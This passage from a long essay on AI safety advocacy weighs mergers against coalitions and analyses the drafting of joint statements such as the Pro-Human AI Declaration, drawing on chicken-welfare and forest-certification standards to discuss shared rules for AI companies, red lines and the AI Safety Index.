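These details matter because coalition co-founders also founded or co-founded three of the five organisations on the committee. If each organisation has one vote and the majority wins, those three can together decide any question. The Future of Life Institute and Omidyar Network also make grants, so a small member that hopes for one may hesitate to oppose them. A group thinking of joining should therefore ask for the rules before there is a dispute, although none of this means that the committee will treat members badly.

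So far the coalition has mostly built the organisation it needs to act, with members, leaders, a division of labour and a newsletter. It describes its workstreams as tasks and lists no law, design or campaign that has come out of them, which is normal for a new organisation. A fair early test would be whether its members do something together that they would not have done separately, such as supporting one draft bill in several states.

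### Why mergers are rare

Zald and McCarthy think it is naive to expect all of a movement's organisations to merge, because leaders usually want their own organisations to survive. They also think merging would make the movement less likely to succeed. A movement with many organisations can appeal to more kinds of people and try more tactics, and is harder for the authorities to suppress. A single organisation would, however, have lower administrative costs and could speak for the whole movement.

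Van Dyke and Amos mention mergers mainly from trade unions. They attribute this to unions' need to represent workers, which gives rivals a strong reason either to fight or to combine. Even then, rivals have to narrow their differences first. The American Federation of Labor and the Congress of Industrial Organizations merged only after the Federation broadened its policy goals to bring them closer to the Congress's, according to research that Van Dyke and Amos review. The women's suffrage associations also narrowed their differences before they merged in 1890.

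Advocacy groups sometimes talk about merging because their movement is declining and none of them can survive alone. When victory seems close, they are more likely to form an alliance, since money is easy to raise and no group's survival is in doubt. In 2026, interest in AI safety and funding for it are growing, but so little of the money reaches PauseAI that it may still have to consider a merger.

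### The case for staying apart

Cooperation can also make a movement easier to damage. Anton Leicht argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that AI safety groups are already too tightly clustered. The same few funders chose which organisations to start, the same circle of leaders decided which ideas to pursue, and new groups copied the successful ones. Safety organisations now resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else, so if one makes a political mistake, politicians blame them all.

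Leicht's example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Some groups took a large risk by trying to get it past a Democratic establishment that was friendly to the technology industry. When the effort failed, he writes, most safety organisations suffered for it, including those that had not taken the risk. He wants groups to differ enough that one can take such a risk alone.

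Good strategies can interfere with each other. To win over unions, an advocate might need to sound sceptical of technology and argue for protecting existing jobs. National security officials might then dismiss that advocate as a left-wing opponent of progress. One organisation can't appeal to both groups convincingly, but two could if outsiders believed they really were different. Leicht would also separate the kinds of work that many groups now combine. Some organisations would report only what experts agree on, others would research policy, and others would campaign as loudly as they liked.

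He thinks groups should disagree in public, so that each can point to its record when somebody else gets into trouble, but that the differences must be genuine. This is a sensible warning, because if a journalist discovered a secret agreement to stage quarrels, it would do far more harm than an open alliance. A plain written agreement about who does what would be much less embarrassing.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* extends the argument to protest. He fears that a popular movement would damage expert groups, because people who know little about AI safety would judge all of it by the most extreme protesters. He also thinks that paying to build a movement would make existing public support look artificial. The senators who removed the preemption clause in 2025 believed that voters' opposition to it was genuine, and they might have been less impressed if the clause's supporters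 could have traced voters' calls to a funded campaign. He also expects other causes to take a movement over, because anger at technology companies is easier to sustain than support for AI safety policies. Those policies must keep changing as the technology does, and there is no figure like road deaths to show supporters whether they are working.

PauseAI's organisers have responded to a similar objection, raised under their fundraising appeal, that skilled political operators would capture any movement they built. They say public concern about AI is rising anyway and somebody will use it. They therefore want to build an organisation with a clear demand, local leaders and a culture in which members watch for attempts to mislead them, which they think is harder to capture than a crowd. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less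 about extinction than about other harms, but says volunteers bring their conversations with politicians back to extinction. When one volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, another chapter's representative, who had experience in climate campaigns, warned within minutes that companies could exploit the guidelines, as they had done with greenwashing.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear of capture, although it rests on the organisers' own anecdotes. It doesn't answer Leicht's point about expert groups, because even a perfectly disciplined demonstration could embarrass a research institute whose staff advise a cautious minister. The movement's better defence on that point is that it can get constituents to write to politicians about AI, which another expert report would not do. An Australian volunteer recalled a politician's staff claiming that no constituent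 had ever raised AI with them.

Leicht's case also needs more evidence. He does not measure the harm that SB 1047 did to groups that stayed out of the fight, and AI safety organisations were among the winners less than a year later, when the Senate removed the preemption clause. The petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house, which drew PauseAI into the coverage, is better evidence for his case. But PauseAI had no coalition with the attacker, so staying out of coalitions would not have protected it. Doing so would protect other groups only if the public could tell the groups apart.

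His advice leaves room for cooperation. He supports narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as young people or artists, and these groups could still divide up the work or lobby separately against the same clause. He has most reason to oppose a merger or a standing coalition with a prominent common name.

### Matching the form to the groups

The choice depends mainly on how much the groups agree on and how soon they have to act. They can work through it in this order:

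1. Ask whether the groups need to be seen together. If each can do its part alone, a domain agreement is enough, and a few conversations may settle it.
2. If they do need to be seen together, check that they agree on both the demand and how people will behave. If they do, an event coalition can be ready in weeks. If they agree only on the demand, each can make the same request in its own name.
3. If the work will take years, choose a hard decision that is likely to come up and ask each group separately what it would do. If the answers conflict and nobody would accept being outvoted, they should keep to one event at a time. Otherwise they can form a standing coalition, with written rules on votes, money and leaving.
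4. Consider a merger only if the groups agree on nearly everything, have no deadline close at hand, and would lose few supporters, donors or contacts by becoming one.

For the third step, opponents of preemption could ask one another what they think of a national law that overrode all state AI laws except those on child safety. If their answers differed, they could still sign a joint letter when Congress was about to vote on a total ban on state AI laws, but hiring a joint director that month would be a mistake.

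A short deadline favours the looser forms because hiring people and agreeing on rules take time. But a standing coalition that already exists can respond to a surprise bill within days, so groups that expect a series of such bills have a reason to build one in a quiet period, even though their supporters are least interested then.

When the answers are unclear, a looser form of cooperation is safer, because groups can move closer later and usually find it harder to separate. Gensuikyo and Gensuikin never carried out their promised merger, but they held joint conferences for nine summers.

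## Writing a position that rival groups will sign

Most forms of cooperation need a text that every group will endorse. Drafters face a trade-off, because a specific demand on a government may also give some group a reason not to sign. Four well-known AI statements have handled this differently.

| Text | Length | What it asks for | Who published it | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several paragraphs | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Future of Life Institute | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk |
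| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | That the world give priority to reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Center for AI Safety | Researchers and company heads, including Sam Altman |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Future of Life Institute | More than 50,000 people soon after its release |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | More than 800 words | 33 principles on safety, work, children, liberty and liability | Future of Life Institute, after workshops with other groups | 908 people and 313 organisations |

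More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, according to a 2026 article in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a specific demand is easy to check, and six months later the laboratories had clearly not stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed, started an AI company the same year. The letter also included a lengthy argument for the pause, but researchers whose work it cited rejected that argument.

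The extinction statement is a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it contains almost no argument to reject. A biography from the Future of Life Institute credits David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, with initiating it. The statement names no policy, so Altman could sign it and keep building AI, but legislators had nothing to vote for. Signatures like his made the fear look respectable.

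The superintelligence statement is nearly as short but names a policy, a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the signatories included five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement did not explain how anyone would carry out the prohibition. The writer Scott Alexander was among those who defended it, arguing that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

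Ball is right that nobody could enforce the statement as it stands. But if it had specified a method, such as a legal limit on the computing power a company may use, some people who agreed with the aim would have refused to sign because they disliked the method. Alexander's defence works only if somebody works out the details afterwards.

The number of signatures is a poor way to rank these texts. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement in a minute, but an organisation may need its board's approval to sign and has members who can complain. A legislator may care more about one teachers' union's signature than about a thousand from individuals.

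### The meeting in New Orleans

In late January 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought together about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, reported that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included trade unionists, church leaders, conservative academics, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and pro-Trump commentators.

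Keeping the guest list secret makes a boycott harder, because a group can't stay away to avoid a rival it doesn't know is coming. It also prevents people from making an informed choice, and someone who would have refused on principle could reasonably feel tricked. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was present. A union official could therefore explore an agreement with an ally of Steve Bannon without immediately having to defend it to members.

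The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate. She had seen companies' views dominate other conferences because of their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, the institute brought more than 100 people, many of them leading figures in technology, to a conference at Asilomar in California, where they wrote 23 principles for AI research. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, were among the endorsers. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said that former colleagues now led large corporations trying to build general AI before their rivals.

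Leaving companies out makes it easier to agree on criminal penalties for their executives. But legislators then can't tell from the text which rules the industry would accept and which it would spend heavily to defeat.

The drafting began before New Orleans. Hardin mentions several in-person workshops. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who now works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Nguyen about an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not get to New Orleans but took part in the drafting. She had been talking for months to Max Tegmark, the institute's other well-known co-founder, and found that his group's outlook closely matched her union's rules for AI in schools.

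At the meeting, Aguirre asked participants to produce a declaration by the end. Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, *Keep the Future Human*, describes discussions of three questions: whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, what it would do to human dignity, and whether people would keep their freedom and privacy. Three of the declaration's five parts closely match those questions, which suggests that the organisers had settled much of the outline in advance. That is a sensible way to help 90 strangers finish a text in three days, but it gives the organisers a lot of influence over what the text covers.

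According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the declaration. If all 90 took part, about five people did not approve it. Allen was surprised by how quickly the attendees agreed on many subjects, including that AI alone should not control lethal weapons and that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots.

The 94% is impressive for such a mixed group, but the institute chose the group's members. The figure also covers only the positions that made it into the declaration. Neither Nguyen nor the institute says what share of support a principle needed to be included, or lists any proposals that failed. An organiser who wants to copy the method would learn more from the failed proposals.

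### What the principles cover

Dawn reported that there were 34 principles, and Hardin 33. The final text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33. An earlier draft includes one of them twice, a principle about honest descriptions of what AI systems can do, which probably explains the difference. The principles fall into five parts:

- **Keeping humans in charge** has seven principles. They require an off-switch for powerful systems and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and they prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it.
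- **Avoiding concentration of power** has six, which oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts and major social changes without democratic support.
- **Protecting the human experience** has seven. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and test chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them.
- **Human agency and liberty** has six, on privacy, free speech and religion, among other subjects. One would deny AI systems legal personhood.
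- **Responsibility and accountability** has seven, including legal liability for developers and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

Some principles, such as the one on labels, are almost instructions for a law. Others, such as the one that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", leave nearly everything open to interpretation. A socialist could read that as a case for public ownership, and a conservative as a case for lower prices.

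Small changes in wording can matter too. The October 2025 statement asked for consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the declaration asks for consensus that it *can* be. The declaration's condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a careful developer could do it safely while doubting that the actual developers would. A company's lawyer would notice this difference, though nothing indicates that the drafters intended it.

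*Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report, counted more than 40 organisations behind the declaration when it was released. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website now lists 313, including PauseAI and ControlAI. No organisation appears to have explained publicly why it declined to sign. Groups that dislike a text usually don't comment on it, so an organiser who wants to know their reasons has to ask.

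### Five groups and four demands

The number of demands in a position affects how many groups sign it. In an invented example, five groups are considering four policies. Audits would let outside experts inspect AI systems. Liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Licensing would require government permission to build the most powerful systems, and a ban would prohibit superintelligence.

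| Group | Audits | Liability | Licensing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose each group signs a text only if it accepts every demand in it. A text with audits as its only demand gets five signatures. Adding liability loses E and leaves four, adding licensing loses D and leaves three, and adding the ban loses C and leaves two. The groups' positions are nested, meaning that each group accepts every demand that the group below it accepts. The drafter can therefore start with audits and add one demand at a time until the next one would lose too much support.

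How much a joint text should ask for depends on its audience. If a committee chair will hold a hearing on any text that at least three groups support, the best single text asks for audits, liability and licensing. Sending separate letters on these three demands and the ban would do no better, because only two groups would sign the letter on the ban.

Now suppose E accepts a ban as well as audits, but still rejects liability and licensing. A religious group, for instance, could consistently hold this position if it thought that nobody should build superintelligence and also distrusted lawsuits and government permits as ways to control ordinary businesses.

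| Text | Signatures before E changes its mind | Signatures after |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 5 | 5 |
| Audits and liability | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, liability and licensing | 3 | 3 |
| All four demands | 2 | 2 |
| Liability alone | 4 | 4 |
| Licensing alone | 3 | 3 |
| Ban alone | 2 | 3 |

The long text still has two signatures, because E won't accept liability or licensing. But a letter containing only the ban now has three, from A, B and E. With separate letters, each of the four demands has at least three supporters and gets a hearing, while a single text can get a hearing for at most three of them. A drafter who looked only at the long text's two signatures would not discover that a majority of the groups wanted a ban.

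Separate letters also have drawbacks. Each needs its own round of phone calls and approvals. A legislator who receives four letters can grant the easiest request and ignore the others, so A and B might prefer one text that keeps audits and the ban together. The example also gives every group equal weight. If D were the only group with friends in the governing party, losing D to gain licensing would be a bad trade.

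Hundreds of organisations signed a declaration with 33 demands, even though the example suggests that very few would. The main reason is probably that they didn't have to accept every demand. Signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so a group can sign despite disliking two or three. Many of the principles are also broad enough that hardly any advocacy group would object to them. Signing also doesn't commit a group to spend money or support a particular bill.

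Polling by the institute has the same limitation. Nguyen reports that 69% of voters supported the least popular principle tested, which was on monopolies and concentrated control. But people who agree that humanity should stay in control of AI haven't yet heard what they would have to give up for it.

### When a shared word hides a disagreement

The members of a conflationary alliance unite behind a word or demand that they understand differently. Critics of broadly worded positions fear that such an alliance will grow quickly and then fail when it has to choose a policy, or that one faction will win power in everyone's name and use it to enact its own interpretation.

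Advocates who fear superintelligence also worry that a campaign about keeping AI human could attract millions of people without teaching them much about the danger. The policies these advocates think would help are drastic, such as strict limits on private ownership of AI chips or an international pause negotiated with China, and they doubt that politicians would adopt them without a fairly accurate picture of the danger. If the campaign won labels on AI-generated videos, most of its supporters might be satisfied and stop campaigning.

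There is some evidence that the supporters have other concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk below job losses and harm to human relationships. In the same article, Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, said that Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". All four want tighter control of AI companies, but Sanders and Bannon would be on opposite sides if Congress voted on their plans for China.

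Groups don't need the same reasons to support the same policy. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could have pressed for child safety alone, but legislators would feel more pressure from several unions, religious organisations and some political opponents together. Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people of every party oppose. The pure food campaigners cooperated in this way a century earlier.

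Allen's comparison works because people who object to poisoned water all want someone to remove the poison. Whether AI groups also want the same thing depends on the demand. They can easily agree on "no legal personhood". A law that stopped AI systems from owning property or being sued would satisfy both a church that thinks only humans are persons and a lawyer who fears that companies will blame their software for harm, without either having to persuade the other.

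"Humanity must remain in control" is much less clear. One bill might require a manager to approve any decision by an AI system to dismiss a worker, while another might stop companies from training systems above a certain size. A union might think the first bill was what it had signed up for, while PauseAI would probably choose the second. If each group would consider the other's bill irrelevant, they haven't agreed on a policy, even though they signed the same sentence.

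Before publishing anything, an organiser can check whether the groups mean the same thing by each demand. The organiser writes two or three short imaginary bills for each demand and asks every group, separately, which of them would satisfy it. If the answers match, the groups agree on the demand and can keep their own reasons for it. If the answers differ, the drafter should make the demand more specific or use it only as a general statement of values.

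Signatories' different reasons can also start to matter again later. Suppose most scientists came to agree that superintelligence could be safe. A signatory who had worried only about losing control would then accept lifting the prohibition, while one who thought machines should not replace human workers would want to keep it. The declaration's two conditions postpone this disagreement, and nobody has said who would decide whether they had been met. The reply is therefore more convincing for a single decision, such as a vote on one bill, than for a coalition that must keep making decisions for years.

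Leaving the reasons out of a text also lets critics guess at them. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the second half of the personhood principle, which holds that nobody should design AI systems that would deserve to be persons. The author guesses that the drafters wanted to stop companies from escaping liability or to prevent a concentration of power, and argues that other laws could do both. But the author is open to much the same rule for a different reason, seeing a better case for banning artificial sentience that resembles the case for restricting human cloning. The author thinks such a decision needs an open, international process and "not a bunch of Westerners in New Orleans".

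This is one person's view, but drafters could still learn from it. The principle combines a legal rule with a much more debatable claim about how to design AI. Splitting them into two principles would have let people sign the legal rule without the design claim.

### Who decides, who can object and who speaks

Drafters have to choose how much agreement a demand needs. Under unanimity, the five groups in the example could ask only for audits, because any group can veto the other demands. If four out of five were enough, they could add liability, but Group E would then have to sign a text it partly rejects, record an objection or leave. Unanimity suits a short text and a coalition that needs to keep every member. A supermajority suits a longer text, provided that outvoted groups have an acceptable way to stay.

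A supermajority vote of all participants can hide one group's united opposition. If five of 90 participants object, they might be unconnected, or they might be all the representatives of one religious tradition. In the second case, the coalition could lose an entire constituency over a principle with 94% support. Requiring a majority within each main camp, such as unions, faith groups and safety organisations, would reveal this before publication. It would also give each camp a veto, so it works best with only a few camps.

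The declaration gives signatories two ways to object. The first is to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. This wording covers everyone and takes no extra negotiation, but a legislator can't tell which principles a signatory would defend. The second is to add a supplemental statement, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, did. This can make a signatory's position much clearer, but if fifty organisations each added one, few people would read them. A simpler method is to number the demands and print beside each group's name the numbers of the demands it does not support.

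Groups can easily overlook who owns the text while they are getting on well. The owner controls the website and the list of names, and usually decides when to publish. The Future of Life Institute was careful to write and sign the declaration's preamble alone, so the other groups endorsed the principles but not the institute's description of a "race to replace" humanity. Around the same time, the institute also launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. Signatories to a shared text should ask whether the owner may use their names in advertisements, and whether it can change the wording without asking them again.

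Ekō, a campaigning organisation that had signed the declaration, soon published a petition for the same text in a different tone. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presents the declaration as a fight against billionaires such as Musk and Altman who want to make the rich "even more filthy rich", although its signatories include Richard Branson, the billionaire founder of Virgin. The petition form, Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), has a target of one million signatures, but it lists only the declaration's five headings and links to the full text. A million signatures would show support for those headings, and it would be misleading to tell Congress that a million people want criminal penalties for executives.

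Ekō is entitled to its own reasons, and angry language may well attract more signatures, but readers may assume that all the signatories share one group's reasons. At the London march in February 2026, PauseAI's British branch reduced this risk by keeping its demands and sign-up page separate from Pull the Plug's.

Organisers also need to get signatories' names right. The Verge had to correct Nguyen's report because information from the institute had named the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, as a signatory, when it was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, that had signed. A federation official who sees it listed as backing a position it never discussed may become much more cautious about the next letter. To avoid this, whoever collects the names can ask each organisation for its exact legal name and for written confirmation from someone with authority to sign.

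A few rules, printed below the text, would settle most of these matters before anyone has to argue about them:

1. Each signatory supports every numbered demand except those listed beside its name.
2. The host may correct spelling, but any other change needs fresh consent from every signatory.
3. Anyone may quote the text, but no signatory may claim to speak for the others or give their reasons for signing.
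4. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the host will remove its name within two working days.

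## Agreeing on common standards for AI companies

A company can learn from a declaration with hundreds of signatures what a movement wants, but not what it would have to do to satisfy the signatories. For that, the groups need a standard, a rule specific enough to judge whether a company has kept it. Each group can write its own, but separate standards often benefit the companies more than the movement.

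### One standard or several

American chicken farming has many standards. *BCC comparisons*, published by campaigners for one of them, the Better Chicken Commitment, compares that standard's limit on crowding with those of eight other schemes. The Commitment allows 6 pounds of live chicken per square foot. American Humane Certified allows 7, and the guidelines of the National Chicken Council, an industry body, allow between 6.5 and 9, depending on the weight of the birds. The One Health Certified label lets a producer choose between the Council's rules and American Humane's. Under the loosest limit, a farmer can keep 50% more chicken by weight in the same shed than the Commitment allows, and the buyer can still truthfully advertise a welfare standard.

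If three advocacy groups each had their own rule on safety testing, an AI company could adopt the least demanding one and quote that group's praise whenever the other two complained. That group would also have a victory to show its donors, so all three would have a reason to ask for less.

A single standard also makes promises easier to check. If one group wants tests of "frontier models" and another wants tests of "high-risk systems", a company can reply that it tests its models responsibly, and nobody can say that it has broken its word. But if several companies promise to meet the same rule by the same date, a journalist can list the ones that failed.

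But if every group has a veto, the shared rule may be weaker than what the most demanding group could have won from some companies on its own. A shared standard can also stop groups from finding out what works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, AI systems increasingly reached the top of the tests of their abilities. A standard that named one of those tests would have become useless, and every group would have had to agree on a replacement. Groups with separate standards could have tried several replacements at once.

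### The Better Chicken Commitment

In 2016, scientists from several animal welfare organisations agreed on the worst problems in raising chickens for meat. Five groups published a joint statement in January 2017. By September 2019 ten groups, including the Humane Society of the United States, Mercy For Animals and The Humane League, supported the statement, and they renamed it the Better Chicken Commitment.

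In the Better Chicken Commitment (2019), a letter to food companies, these groups explained that they generally couldn't take a common position because they often disagreed on issues and tactics. But they had agreed on the four main welfare problems and on two versions of a policy, either of which they all regarded as meaningful progress. Groups that preferred different wording could therefore accept the same companies' pledges.

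The Better Chicken Commitment's current American policy requires companies to buy only chicken that meets these criteria:

- no more than 6 pounds of bird per square foot, and no cages
- at least 3 inches of loose litter, 8 hours of continuous light and 6 hours of darkness a day, and perches, straw bales or something similar
- slaughter with gas that stuns the birds irreversibly before workers handle them
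- breeds from an approved list, which generally grow more slowly
- yearly public reports and audits by an outside body

Each criterion needs a deadline, and companies have usually given themselves three to seven years. Most of the criteria are easy to test. For example, an auditor can measure the depth of the litter with a ruler and look up the breed.

Companies signed up quickly, and more than 200 in the United States and Canada had pledged by August 2022 to comply by 2024, according to the Better Chicken Commitment's timeline. The groups then removed the fixed year from the standard so that new companies could choose a later one. Compliance was much harder to see, since *ChickenTrack report highlights Better Chicken Commitment progress* (The National Provisioner, April 2024) reported that only 22% of the North American signatories were publishing their progress.

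Europe has its own version, the European Chicken Commitment, adapted to EU law. Forty organisations back it, according to the Albert Schweitzer Foundation's *European Chicken Commitment*. More than 410 companies have signed, and Compassion in World Farming, one of the groups that campaign for it, tracks the 107 most influential. Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare* reports the results that Compassion in World Farming published in March 2026. Ten companies fully met the criterion on natural light, and eight met the one on crowding. Only the British supermarket Waitrose and two Norwegian companies met the whole standard. Thirty-six companies had switched less than 10% of their supply to approved breeds, and 31 had not reported.

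The breed rule has also driven companies away. In February 2026, eight British hospitality businesses, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, left the Commitment and formed their own Sustainable Chicken Forum with a rival standard, despite the campaigners' agreement. Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* counts 18 brands that withdrew, many of which blamed the change of breed.

THL UK, the British branch of The Humane League, has admitted that it overestimated how fast pledges would turn into change. It had expected broilers to follow the example of eggs, where companies gave up cages fairly quickly. It also points to what did change in Britain:

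| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | About 95% of production at 38 kg per square metre | About 80% at 30 kg per square metre |
| Natural light and enrichment, such as perches | Almost none | About 95% of chickens |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |

THL UK thinks this would probably not have happened without the campaigns. But it depends on donors who want to hear that, and it can't compare Britain with a similar country that had no campaigns. The timing gives its claim some support. After Sainsbury's adopted the lower crowding limit in 2023, seven more of Britain's twelve main supermarkets followed, although most did not change breeds.

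Cost may explain why the breed rule fared worse. Poultry News reported that a study commissioned by the European poultry industry put the extra production cost of the full European standard at 37.5% per kilogram. Compassion in World Farming published a detailed reply to the study. Even if the true figure is much lower, the breed rule still requires a restaurant chain's supplier to change its whole flock, which putting in windows does not.

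This is a problem for any standard with several parts. Nando's had reached at least 50% on crowding when it withdrew from the whole commitment. If the groups had let companies adopt one criterion at a time, Nando's might have stayed. But campaigners regard breed as the most important criterion, because birds that grow too fast suffer health problems however much light and space they have. A separate pledge on windows would have let companies claim progress while avoiding the change campaigners most wanted.

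Disputes among the groups also continue. No organisation runs the Better Chicken Commitment. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a company that needs more time should contact its "chosen NGO partner" and provide evidence that it has tried. Published guidance limits how much extra time that partner can allow, but a company may still look for the most lenient partner. Groups that share a standard therefore also need a shared rule on extensions.

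The groups can also still disagree about everything else. Compassion in World Farming's *Revised Good Chicken Award* guidance stresses that the organisation has agreed with the other European signatories only on the new criteria. World Animal Protection ranks 27 restaurant brands against the same standard, but calls it a minimum and wants the law to go further. Groups like these can compete for attention with different campaigns and rankings while companies still face one set of criteria.

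### Two labels for wood

Forest campaigners also agreed on a standard, and forest owners responded with their own. After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, environmental organisations including WWF worked with timber traders and community groups to set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which held its founding assembly in Toronto in 1993. The FSC sets rules for managing forests, and wood from forests that pass an audit can carry its label. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes.

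Many forest owners did not want to join a body in which the other two chambers could outvote them. In Sweden, the family forest owners' association walked out of talks on a national FSC standard in 1997, largely over Sami herders' right to graze reindeer on private land. Owners of small woods also complained about the cost of certification. In 1999, forest owners' organisations from 11 European countries founded PEFC, originally short for Pan European Forest Certification. It endorses national schemes that meet its requirements, and in 2005 it endorsed the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American paper industry had started a decade earlier.

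Industry bodies proposed that the schemes recognise each other's certificates. Environmental groups objected that wood from the weaker scheme would then sell as equal to wood from their own. A merger would also have meant deciding again who had the votes, and neither side had much reason to give up its own system.

Competition led both schemes to change their rules. The American industry scheme at first relied on companies reporting on themselves, but it added outside audits and a more independent board after campaigners pressed large retailers to prefer FSC wood. PEFC's 2010 revision strengthened its rules on workers' rights and the consent of indigenous peoples. The FSC, meanwhile, made itself easier to join by letting products carry its label with less than 100% certified wood and by simplifying its procedures for small forests.

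The sociologist Christine Overdevest argued in 2010 that public comparisons between the schemes had pushed the weaker ones to raise their standards. This supports rivalry between schemes, but the effect depends on somebody making the comparisons and on buyers caring about them. By the early 2020s PEFC covered roughly 290 million hectares and the FSC roughly 160 million, with some forests certified by both, and a retailer that asked only for "certified wood" could buy wood certified by either.

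If campaigners set a standard and AI companies respond with their own, the forest case suggests that the campaigners should keep theirs and publish the differences. This works only if both standards are precise enough to compare.

### Red lines and report cards

AI safety advocates have two obvious starting points for a shared standard. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 is addressed to governments, while the AI Safety Index grades companies.

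| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Future of Life Institute |
| Other support | More than 50 organisations signed | Seven outside experts grade; other groups supply evidence and criteria |
| Request | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Better practice on 37 indicators in six areas |
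| Result | A company or government keeps to a limit or crosses it | Grades from A+ to F |
| Threshold an outsider can test | None in the call | Some yes-or-no indicators, but no overall pass mark |

The call's website gives examples of red lines, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but the call does not fix a list. Even the last example, which sounds absolute, does not settle whether a model crosses the line if it copies itself only inside a sealed test, or only after a person gives it the password to another computer. A CeSIA staff member has conceded that red lines have so far been largely vague and not yet possible to implement. The call leaves governments to make them precise. This helped so many organisations to sign it, but none of them can yet use it to say that a company has crossed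 a red line.

The Index is much more detailed. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies, from Anthropic (C+) to Mistral (F). Its indicators range from watermarks and users' privacy to plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. Groups that worry about present harms and groups that worry about extinction can both find their concerns in it.

Advocacy groups might not agree on how much each concern should count. The Future of Life Institute averages a company's grades in six areas to get its overall grade, so existential safety counts for one sixth. A company that raised its grade for sharing information from D to B would gain a third of a point overall, the same as if it had raised its existential safety grade from F to C. PauseAI is unlikely to consider these improvements equal. If the standard were a red line instead, a company couldn't make up for crossing it by publishing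 more documents.

Anyone can easily check some of the Index's indicators, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) or has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute published. A rival organisation might like nearly all the criteria but hesitate to adopt a scorecard that rewards companies for supporting another group's campaign.

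Most of the other indicators need expert judgement. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within an area, keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. An outsider can read the published evidence and disagree with a grade, but can't recalculate it. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in an edition that added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and on safety incidents, so OpenAI's conduct might not fully explain the fall.

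Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to certain dangers. Readers can confirm this without relying on grades by comparing the old policies with the new ones. They can do so only because the companies had put definite pledges in writing.

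The two projects share people as well as aims. Stuart Russell, who directs one of the organisations behind the red lines call, is on the Index's panel. So is Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety policies, provided criteria and evidence, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the research on whistleblowing. This help does not amount to a joint demand. SaferAI, for example, left all the scoring to the panel.

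Each project could supply something the other lacks. The Index's reviewers want OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their danger thresholds measurable, and an agreed red line would be such a threshold. The Index could then report which companies had kept to it. Without such an agreement, companies can choose among scorecards as food companies choose among labels. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and put IBM first. The AI Safety Index does not grade IBM. IBM could advertise its first place without explaining that the two indexes measure different things.

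### What "independent testing" leaves open

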